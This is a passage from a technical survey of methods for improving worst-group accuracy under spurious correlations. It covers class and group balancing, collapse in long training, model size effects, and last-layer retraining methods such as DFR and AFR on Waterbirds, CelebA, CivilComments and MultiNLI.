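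Chatterji and colleagues compare subsampling with every possible method, but only on the hardest distributions. Their result implies that discarding majority data does little harm in those cases, but not that keeping it is harmful, so well-tuned RWG could have the same rate. The result is therefore consistent with the near tie between tuned RWG and SUBG, but it can't explain why SUBG loses so little accuracy without regularization.

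Work on unequal classes under other assumptions suggests that keeping majority data can help somewhat. Xia and Klusowski assume that the model can represent the correct function. Their bound for random oversampling, which repeats minority examples, has one term that shrinks as the full dataset grows and another that shrinks only as the number of minority examples grows. Discarding data makes the first term larger, but when the minority class is small, the second term usually dominates, so the guarantees for oversampling and subsampling are similar. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, derived exact formulas for linear support vector machines with many features. They found that both discarding majority examples and adding minority ones, in combination, improves performance, so subsampling alone isn't always the best choice even for linear classifiers.

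A larger improvement would need some knowledge of how the groups differ. Chatterji and colleagues argue that researchers should design methods around the structure of a particular shift instead of seeking one that works on every shift. In Waterbirds, for example, the background has no effect on what kind of bird is in the picture. A method that used this fact could learn about beaks and feet from the 1,057 waterbirds on water and apply what it learned to waterbirds on land. The two groups hardly overlap when compared pixel by pixel, but they would overlap almost completely in a representation that ignored the background.

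The amount of overlap may therefore depend on the model as well as the data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) similarly uses how separable subgroups are in the model's internal representation to predict how much their balance affects performance. The paper reports that these predictions match results across several datasets and models better than the usual assumption that an underrepresented group always benefits from more data. It also notes that separability estimates are unreliable for small samples, which is a problem for groups as small as the 56 waterbirds on land.

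## Balancing classes when group labels are missing

Group balancing requires a label for the spurious attribute of every training example. These labels are often expensive, and for attributes like gender or religion they can raise privacy problems. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which attribute is spurious. Class labels are always available, so anyone can balance the classes. Whether this helps the worst group depends largely on which class the small groups belong to.

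### What class balancing changes

Class balancing treats all examples of a class alike, so the share of each attribute within a class stays the same. It changes how the classes are distributed within each attribute. Let $y=1$ be the smaller of two classes and $\gamma$ the ratio of the class sizes. Balancing then multiplies the odds of the smaller class by $\gamma$, whatever the attribute:

$$\frac{P_{\text{bal}}(y=1 \mid a)}{P_{\text{bal}}(y=0 \mid a)} \;=\; \gamma \cdot \frac{P(y=1 \mid a)}{P(y=0 \mid a)}$$

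In CelebA, $\gamma$ is 5.71, and class balancing raises the share of blond people from 2.0% to 10.6% among men and from 24.2% to 64.6% among women. The odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men both before and after balancing. By this measure, class balancing never weakens a spurious correlation.

The table shows the effect of class subsampling on each group, calculated from the group sizes.

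| Dataset | Group | All data | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) | 12,550 (25.9%) |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 (41.1%) | 11,717 (24.1%) |
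| | Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 22,880 (47.1%) |
| | Blond men | 1,387 (0.85%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |
| CivilComments | Not toxic, no identity | 148,186 (55.1%) | 18,958 (31.1%) |
| | Not toxic, identity | 90,337 (33.6%) | 11,557 (18.9%) |
| | Toxic, no identity | 12,731 (4.7%) | 12,731 (20.9%) |
| | Toxic, identity | 17,784 (6.6%) | 17,784 (29.1%) |

In CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, blond people. Class subsampling keeps every blond man and more than triples their share of the data. But it also makes gender a more useful predictor. On the full data, a classifier that uses only gender can't beat always answering "not blond". On the balanced data, it reaches 71.3% accuracy by answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man. Any benefit to blond men therefore comes from making blond hair more common, so that recognizing it matters more for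 the loss.

Waterbirds has a small group in each class. Subsampling to balance the classes keeps all 56 waterbirds on land but cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. A water background also becomes a stronger sign of a waterbird, since the share of waterbirds among images with a water background rises from 85% to 95%.

CivilComments has a weak spurious correlation and a large class imbalance, so balancing the classes nearly balances the groups too. The largest group goes from 12 times the size of the smallest to 1.6 times. In MultiNLI, class balancing changes almost nothing.

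The percentages in the right-hand column are also the expected shares of the batches under class upsampling and of the total weight under loss upweighting by class. The counts apply only to subsampling.

### Three ways of balancing classes in long training runs

LaBonte and colleagues compared the three methods with ERM in 2024. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an 88-million-parameter convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For CivilComments, they fine-tuned BERT Base. They left out MultiNLI because its classes are already balanced.

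The experiments used three random seeds and mostly standard settings, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, which were not tuned for each method. They also did not use early stopping, in order to measure the full effect of overfitting. Training ran for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA and CivilComments, which for CelebA meant about three times as many gradient steps as usual. By the end, the average training loss was about $10^{-4}$ on Waterbirds and $10^{-3}$ on the other two datasets.

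The worst-group accuracy of class upsampling and loss upweighting fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, until both methods were no better than ERM. LaBonte and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse". Class subsampling did not collapse on either dataset, and on CelebA it was the best method, at 74.1%. On Waterbirds, class subsampling did badly, while the other two methods did not collapse. The pattern on the image datasets was the same with a ResNet and with a Swin Transformer, which processes images with attention instead of convolutions.

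They attribute the Waterbirds result to the smaller proportion of landbirds on water after subsampling shrinks the larger class. But class upsampling reached 79.9% even though it lowers that proportion to the same 2.5%, so the proportion can't be the reason. Subsampling must do worse because it leaves only 56 different landbirds on water to learn from, instead of 184. Similarly, all three methods raise the share of blond men in CelebA to 2.9%, so the larger share can't explain why only subsampling kept its advantage.

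The collapse is also relevant to JTT, which stops its first model early and uses that model's mistakes to find the minority groups. If worst-group accuracy is highest early in training and then falls, an early model makes fewer mistakes on those groups than a later one. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that JTT's assumption may hold only with suitable class balancing.

### Possible causes of the collapse

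LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfit to the minority group within the smaller class. Over 20 epochs on CelebA, class upsampling draws each blond man about 67 times, compared with 20 in ordinary training. However, repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse. Models also collapse under loss upweighting, which draws each image only as often as ordinary training does, while upsampling on Waterbirds draws each waterbird about 215 times over 100 epochs without a collapse.

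Another possible explanation is that the effect of the weights fades during long training. This correctly predicts that the weighted models end up close to ERM, but the linear theory predicts a slower change than the one observed. A training loss of $10^{-3}$ corresponds to a typical margin of about 6.9, and a class weight of 5.71 shifts the margin by $\log 5.71 \approx 1.7$, about a quarter of its size. By this rough estimate, the weights should still have had a clear effect on CelebA when training ended. Their effect should have faded more on Waterbirds, where the loss was lower and the class weight smaller.

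The memorization argument fits better, since a large network can satisfy the weights by memorizing the blond men. This is close to what LaBonte and colleagues mean by overfitting, but the argument still doesn't predict which datasets will be affected. Waterbirds may have avoided this problem because class balancing hardly improves its mix of groups, so there was less gain to lose.

Hill and colleagues found in 2025 that neither group upsampling nor upweighting the loss by group prevents the collapse. Worst-group accuracy again dropped sharply when they trained ResNet-50 and BERT Base on CelebA and CivilComments. It stayed stable with group subsampling, which also worked well on Waterbirds, where class subsampling fails. Both subsampling methods leave about 56 landbirds on water, but only group subsampling removes the correlation between class and background.

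In the same experiments, loss upweighting by group also collapsed on MultiNLI, but group upsampling didn't. Hill and colleagues suggest that the weights amplify noise in the small groups. That can't be the whole explanation, since upsampling gives those groups the same weight on average. The collapse may come from the rare, very large steps that loss upweighting takes, since the weights here differ by a factor of up to 44.

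Hill and colleagues attribute the damage to the dynamics of training the whole network, not to the class mix itself, because the instability does not appear when they retrain only the last layer with the same kinds of class balancing.

### The advice against class subsampling

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advised against SUBY because it did poorly in their comparison, sometimes worse than ERM. They suggested that subsampling might easily leave out all of the worst group's examples because there are so few of them.

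The group sizes rule this out for all three datasets with unequal classes. Class subsampling can't remove any blond men from CelebA, since they belong to the class it keeps whole. In Waterbirds, an average of 56 landbirds on water remain, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the group shrinks but never disappears. In CivilComments, where SUBY had its worst result, every group still has more than 11,500 comments. The four groups are also nearly the same size as under SUBG, so the mix of groups probably doesn't explain SUBY's score of 51.2%. LaBonte and colleagues found no comparable failure on this dataset, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

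The two papers' CelebA results differ mostly because they compare the methods at different points in training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels, which let them stop class upsampling before it got worse, and subsampling then had no advantage. LaBonte and colleagues trained every method to the end, when only subsampling had kept its accuracy. They present the other methods' collapse as something earlier work had seen only in a synthetic dataset, but the training curves of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues already show RWY peaking early and then declining on real data.

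Tuning also matters a lot. Class subsampling reached 74.1% on CelebA, below the 79.7% that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got from tuned ERM. On Waterbirds, the best class-balanced result in the 2024 experiments is also below tuned ERM. The networks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, the gain from class subsampling on CelebA is relative to an untuned baseline that has trained for a long time. Someone with group labels for validation could do better by tuning. LaBonte and colleagues tested a situation closer to having no group labels at all, where it isn't possible to tune for worst-group accuracy directly.

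Their rule is to avoid class subsampling if the larger class contains a small minority group. This is sensible, but applying it requires a rough idea of the group sizes, which people without group labels may not have.

### Mixture balancing

Subsampling uses too few examples of the larger class, and upsampling puts too much weight on individual examples of the smaller one. LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise. They discard random examples of the larger class until the class ratio reaches a chosen value between the original ratio and 1 to 1, then train on the remaining data with class upsampling so that the batches are balanced on average. Choosing 1 to 1 gives plain subsampling, and choosing the original ratio gives plain upsampling.

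For example, at a ratio of 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, the method keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds. About 111 of those landbirds are on water, twice as many as with subsampling. During training, each waterbird appears twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times under plain upsampling. The expected mix of groups is the same as for the other class-balancing methods.

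| Dataset | Best class-balancing method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture at 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Subsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | Mixture at 3 to 1 | 77.6% |

Mixture balancing beat the other three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling. This is consistent with the class counts, since subsampling CelebA still leaves 24,267 people who aren't blond, split almost equally between women and men, so more examples from that class add little. On Waterbirds, mixture balancing beat plain upsampling by only 1.2 points with three seeds, which is weak evidence that it is better, though both clearly beat subsampling.

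LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether discarding data is necessary. They kept the full dataset and changed only the sampling, so that batches had a class ratio such as 2 to 1. This did worse than mixture balancing. Like mixture balancing, it reduces the weight on individual examples of the smaller class, but it leaves the batches partly imbalanced.

The class ratio is an additional hyperparameter, and LaBonte and colleagues chose it using group labels in the validation set. Selecting by the accuracy of the worse class, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice on all three datasets.

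*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) makes similar choices for a method that infers the groups. It subsamples on CelebA, because very large weights destabilized training there, and weights the loss on Waterbirds, because subsampling would leave too few images. For two datasets of handwritten digits with extremely small groups, it uses an intermediate scheme that repeats examples from small groups only up to a limit. The trade-off between discarding examples and weighting them seems to be the same for classes and inferred groups.

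### Model size

The harm from model size that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 concerned training with extra weight on the small groups, not plain ERM.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined ERM more widely by varying the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, with pretrained and with random initial weights. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CelebA hair color, and a second CelebA task in which the label is lipstick and the spurious attribute is earrings. They trained all models in a series with the same settings until average training accuracy was close to 100%, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs.

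Larger models didn't do worse on the worst group in any of these series. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet lowered worst-group error by about 18%. Models trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unknown.

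This benefit is modest, and a larger model does not remove the need to deal with the imbalance. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 39.5% in their ERM results, compared with 84.6% for group DRO in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

LaBonte and colleagues then tested class balancing across model sizes, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, starting at 3.4 million parameters, and five of BERT. They give the upper end as 101 million parameters, though their list has BERT Base at 109 million. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. The 40-point gain is probably partly due to the weakness of the smallest models, which may be too small for the task.

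Without class balancing, or with the wrong balancing method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as models grew. The steepest declines were on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with model size in every case, so it would not have revealed the problem.

Fitting all of the training data did not have a consistent effect:

- On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving in models larger than the smallest one that fitted everything.
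- On CivilComments, it declined slightly beyond that point, even with suitable balancing.
- On MultiNLI, no BERT model fitted all of the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose considerably with size.

LaBonte and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference between CivilComments and the image datasets.

They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy now improved much more with model size, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt models did do better than smaller ones, so the architecture or its pretraining must matter as well. On their conference poster, LaBonte and colleagues call the earlier conclusions "overly pessimistic". That seems fair for Waterbirds,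 but their ResNet experiments on CelebA support Pham and colleagues about size.

These results narrow the 2020 finding but don't overturn it. The finding was about weighted training, so it doesn't conflict with Pham and colleagues. It would if it were about ERM on imbalanced classes, as LaBonte and colleagues describe it. The declines on CivilComments with unsuitable balancing resemble the 2020 finding, because large models seem to lose the benefit of the weights there too.

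All of these models are small by current standards, and later work on class balancing hasn't necessarily used larger ones. Hill and colleagues used ResNet-50, BERT Base and a Swin Transformer about the size of ResNet-50. Two other studies from 2025 used newer kinds of models but varied something other than class balance. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning large language models on data in which a spurious pattern had a strength of 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger pattern, and no fine-tuning method was best in every case.

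The second study, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied the share of a subgroup in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Some subgroups did equally well at every share. For skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data contained none of them. Subgroups with a large class imbalance did not consistently benefit from a larger share. The paper ends with a case study on two vision-language models but doesn't test whether class upsampling still collapses in such models.

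### Differences in feature spread after balancing

Class balancing leaves a gap between groups even when it works. LaBonte and colleagues looked for a trace of this gap in the network's features, the numbers $z_i$ that the last layer receives for each input. For each group $g$ with $n_g$ examples and average feature vector $\bar z_g$, they computed the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} (z_i - \bar z_g)(z_i - \bar z_g)^\top$$

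Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the variance of the features in the direction in which the group is most spread out. Within each class $y$, they divided the value for the minority group by the value for the majority group:

$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group in } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group in } y)}$$

A group's error rate can rise when its features become more spread out, even if their center doesn't move. Suppose the features are normally distributed and their center is two standard deviations from the decision boundary. About 2.3% of the group's new examples then fall on the wrong side. If the variance in the direction toward the boundary doubles, the figure rises to 7.9%.

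In small versions of ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT, each trained with the best class-balancing method for the dataset, the ratio was at least 1 for every class and seed, except for one seed on the people in CelebA who aren't blond. That exception isn't surprising, because the two groups in that class are almost the same size. The pattern holds only within a class, since a majority group in one class can be more spread out than a minority group in another.

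LaBonte and colleagues tested whether the ratio is related to accuracy by checking if the class with the highest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. It did in all three runs on each of CelebA and CivilComments, in two of three on Waterbirds, and in one of three on MultiNLI. Guessing would be right half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three, so the MultiNLI result is no better than chance. The agreement on the other datasets is suggestive, but three runs on the same data aren't independent evidence.

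There are two more reasons for caution. The direction of greatest spread may not point towards the decision boundary, and spread parallel to the boundary doesn't cause errors. Small samples also tend to inflate the largest eigenvalue, especially when there are many features, so a group of 56 images could seem more spread out than a group of 1,057 even if their true distributions were equally wide. Recomputing the ratio with the same number of examples from each group would show how much of it comes from group size.

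## What last-layer retraining owes to balanced data

The methods described so far balance the data for the whole network, so users must either discard most of the examples or tune carefully. In last-layer retraining, the network learns its features from all the data, and only the final linear layer, which turns those features into a prediction, learns from balanced data. This is a step towards the method that Sagawa and colleagues were looking for in 2020, one that could use both a large model and the full dataset.

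### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set with ordinary ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. With ResNet-50, each image becomes a list of 2,048 numbers.
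3. Take held-out data with group labels, and keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of this balanced sample and use it as the new last layer.

The held-out data come from each benchmark's validation set. In Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so the balanced sample has only 532 images for 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty, which can set the weights of irrelevant features to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the results. The penalty's strength is the only hyperparameter in the second stage.

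The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in percent, that Kirichenko and colleagues report. They took the SUBG and group DRO scores from earlier papers. The CivilComments results here use overlapping groups, so the earlier SUBG score isn't comparable.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| SUBG | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | |
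| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, and it needs no group labels for the training set. However, it trains on validation data that SUBG and group DRO use only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set (133 compared with 56). Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group labels should train on them. That is sensible advice for practitioners, but following it makes the comparison between algorithms less clean.

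Last-layer retraining also needs data that the network hasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training set worked considerably worse. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted its training images, so its features for those 56 waterbirds on land look more like waterbird features than they would for new images of the same kind.

### Whether ordinary training learns the core features

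DFR can only work if the frozen features contain the information that the old last layer didn't use. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on birds against a plain gray background. With the usual 95% correlation in training, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the gray ones. When they removed the minority groups from training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on gray backgrounds reached 95.5% on the gray images. So the first two networks had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as the third, but ordinary backgrounds lowered their accuracy.

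These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognize birds before they saw Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by applying DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning it on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. Most of the features useful for Waterbirds therefore come from pretraining, so the dataset is poor evidence about what networks learn from biased data.

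Better evidence comes from an artificial task on which Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network without pretraining. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which is the spurious feature, and a picture that is harder to classify in the bottom half, which determines the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the label from the network's features if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to classify than digits. When the the halves had a correlation of 95% or 99% in training, the new layer recovered the label for all three kinds of picture.

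Izmailov and colleagues also used DFR to find out what robust training changes. They trained networks with ERM, RWY, RWG and group DRO, then fitted a new last layer to each using the same kind of balanced data. On Waterbirds, this took ERM from 68.8% to 91.1% and group DRO from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across all their datasets, no method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points. This suggests that group DRO improves how the last layer weights the features but hardly improves the features themselves.

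The same seems to be true of regularization. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after DFR. Group DRO models trained for too long also recovered after last-layer retraining. Long, weakly regularized training therefore seems to damage mainly the last layer.

Retraining the last layer can recover only so much. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture more than shape. When an image's shape and texture conflict, the standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, but training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks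 sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They report significant improvements on several benchmarks from retraining on features selected from all layers.

### Retraining without group labels

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much the balance of that data matters. They started with equal groups and replaced examples from the worst groups with others of the same class. In CelebA, for instance, they reduced the number of blond men from 92 to 23 and increased the number of blond women from 92 to 161. Averaged across the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the total improvement over ERM.

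They therefore proposed class-balanced last-layer retraining, which follows the same steps as DFR but draws the held-out examples so that classes are equally common. They used half of each validation set and the version of CivilComments with four separate groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
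| Retraining, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Retraining, balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing comes close to DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments but falls well short on CelebA and MultiNLI. Group sizes explain the difference. The Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird equally between the backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. Class balancing nearly balances the groups in CivilComments too, but not in CelebA or MultiNLI.

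LaBonte and colleagues also reported what they called a "free lunch". They trained a network on a random 95% of a dataset and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, using class balancing both times. This beat class-balanced ERM on the whole dataset by up to 17 points, with no additional data or labels. It helped on every dataset except MultiNLI. They could not explain the gain, since the two parts have the same group imbalance.

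Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the first model's mistakes to find the small groups, as JTT does. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set. It then computes $\hat p_i$, the probability that this network gives to the correct class, for each example in the remaining 20%. The weight of example $i$ is

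$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. Finally, AFR retrains the last layer with these weights and a penalty for moving far from the original last layer. The held-out data are essential because the network classifies nearly all of its own training examples correctly, so its errors there would reveal little.

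With $\gamma = 0$, the weights only balance the classes. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on examples the first model got wrong. At $\gamma = 4.4$, a completely wrong prediction counts about 81 times as much as a completely confident correct one in the same class. On Waterbirds, each of the four groups then gets between 15% and 31% of the total weight, whereas class balancing alone would give each minority group about 2.5%.

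AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI, which is 0.8 to 3.7 points above JTT's published results. AFR takes only 6% longer than ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to tune $\gamma$ and the penalty, though on Waterbirds about five labeled examples were nearly enough for this tuning.

On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times the size of the group with the lowest, so it takes most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find balancing weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed too. With group-balanced weights, the same retraining reached 86%. JTT is likely to have the same limitation, because it also has to infer the groups from a first model's predictions.

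### An explanation that failed

In 2025, Hill and colleagues tried to explain why retraining on equally imbalanced data would help. Their first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority groups dominate that average, so the original last layer would learn a boundary that favors them. Features of held-out examples don't collapse this way, so a new last layer trained on them could account for the minority groups. Gradient descent would then move this layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the best worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

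They measured collapse with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of features around their class averages, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The value is zero under complete collapse. Storing the two matrices for ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which takes about 2.3 MiB. After an early drop, the measure stayed roughly level on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on the training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

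This test may have missed some collapse. The feature vectors for ResNet-50 have 100,352 entries (2,048 × 7 × 7), which suggests that Hill and colleagues measured the features before the network averages them over the image. The last layer receives only the 2,048 averages, which could collapse even if the full vectors don't.

The evidence also went against the second half of the hypothesis. The retrained last layer was still some distance from the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps. Theory predicts such slow progress, since the worst-case gap shrinks like $\frac{\log\log t}{\log t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Increasing $t$ from a thousand to a million reduces that expression by only about a third.

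Hill and colleagues then compared each group's smallest margin on the held-out data with its test accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments, and 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI. They measured the smallest margin only over correctly classified examples, so a group with many errors can still have a large one. This makes the weak correlations less surprising, but the slow convergence alone rules out the maximum-margin explanation for training runs of ordinary length.

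### Varying the group ratio in both stages

Hill and colleagues next tested whether the data mix alone could explain the gains. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group within a class. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For comparison, they trained ERM models on the two sets combined, so that retraining did not benefit from more data.

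Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when the held-out ratio was lower. The accuracy after retraining was close to that of an ERM model trained entirely at the held-out ratio, especially on CivilComments. The average correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracies was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI.

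The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since each covers only five ratios and any two quantities that rise with group balance will correlate. The finding that retraining can do harm is more convincing. If fitting a new last layer to unseen data had a large benefit of its own, retraining should still help when group balance stays the same or gets slightly worse.

An experiment on the original datasets is consistent with this. Without class balancing in either stage, retraining on data with the same group imbalance was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

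These results suggest a less surprising explanation of the "free lunch". LaBonte and colleagues had used class upsampling in both stages, and class upsampling causes worst-group accuracy to collapse when used to train a whole network on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining therefore started from a model with low worst-group accuracy, which left much room for improvement. On Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues attribute the strong result to the balanced validation set. That can't be the full explanation, because LaBonte and colleagues also saw an improvement on Waterbirds when they split only the training set, which isn't balanced.

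AFR's results fit the explanation well. Its weights nearly balance the groups on Waterbirds, where it does well, but not on CelebA, where exact balance would add about 4 points.

### Separating the data mix from the algorithm

The scores in the first table allow a rough estimate of how much of DFR's gain comes from balanced data. SUBG and DFR both discard examples until the groups are equal in size, but SUBG trains the whole network on what remains. The difference in score between ERM and SUBG therefore estimates the effect of balancing the groups, and the difference between SUBG and DFR estimates what the two-stage procedure adds.

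| Dataset | ERM to SUBG | SUBG to DFR | Share of total gain from balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14.2 points | 3.8 points | 79% |
| CelebA | 38.7 points | 2.7 points | 93% |
| MultiNLI | 3.0 points | 5.8 points | 34% |

This isn't a controlled comparison. The first column includes some benefit from tuning, because the SUBG score, unlike the ERM score, comes from an extensive search that used group labels. The second column includes the benefit of training on validation data. Still, balance seems to account for most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, the two-stage procedure contributes more, probably because SUBG has to learn its features from a small subsample.

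The algorithm also makes balancing easier to use. Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining could restore a model whose first stage had collapsed. On CelebA, it raised a very poor model trained with loss upweighting to the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM model. The balancing method still matters, though one might expect little difference when only a linear layer is trained. DFR with subsampling consistently beat DFR with upsampling or loss upweighting on CelebA.

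Some results don't fit an explanation based only on balance. LaBonte and colleagues also tried adjusting the existing last layer on a small number of held-out examples, instead of fitting a new layer. When they chose examples on which the final model disagreed with an early-stopped copy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.9%. With randomly chosen examples it was 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on all the held-out data, even though random choice doesn't improve group balance on average. The standard deviation for random choice was 6.4 points over three runs, so its advantage over class-balanced retraining could be luck. It could also mean that fitting a new layer from scratch does some harm.

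### When equal groups are not the best mix

In the group-ratio experiment, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain that the best mix for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share, citing *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This fits the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported, in which the small groups of MultiNLI were not always the hard ones.

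Qiao and colleagues learn the weights instead of fixing them in advance. They train a network on most of the data without group labels, then retrain its last layer on a held-out part in which every example has its own weight $w_i$. A small set with group labels serves only as a target. After each retraining, they estimate how the target loss $R$ would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight:

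$$\frac{dR}{dw_i} = -\nabla_\theta R^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, which determines how far the parameters move in response. The method raises the weights of examples where doing so would lower the loss on the target set's worst groups, then retrains and repeats. This calculation would take far too much computation for a whole network, but training only a last layer with an L2 penalty is a convex problem, and $H$ is small enough to invert.

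Learned weights improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 point over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels. The gain is small for a much more complicated procedure, which suggests that simpler ways of using those labels already provide most of the benefit on these benchmarks.

### Errors in group labels

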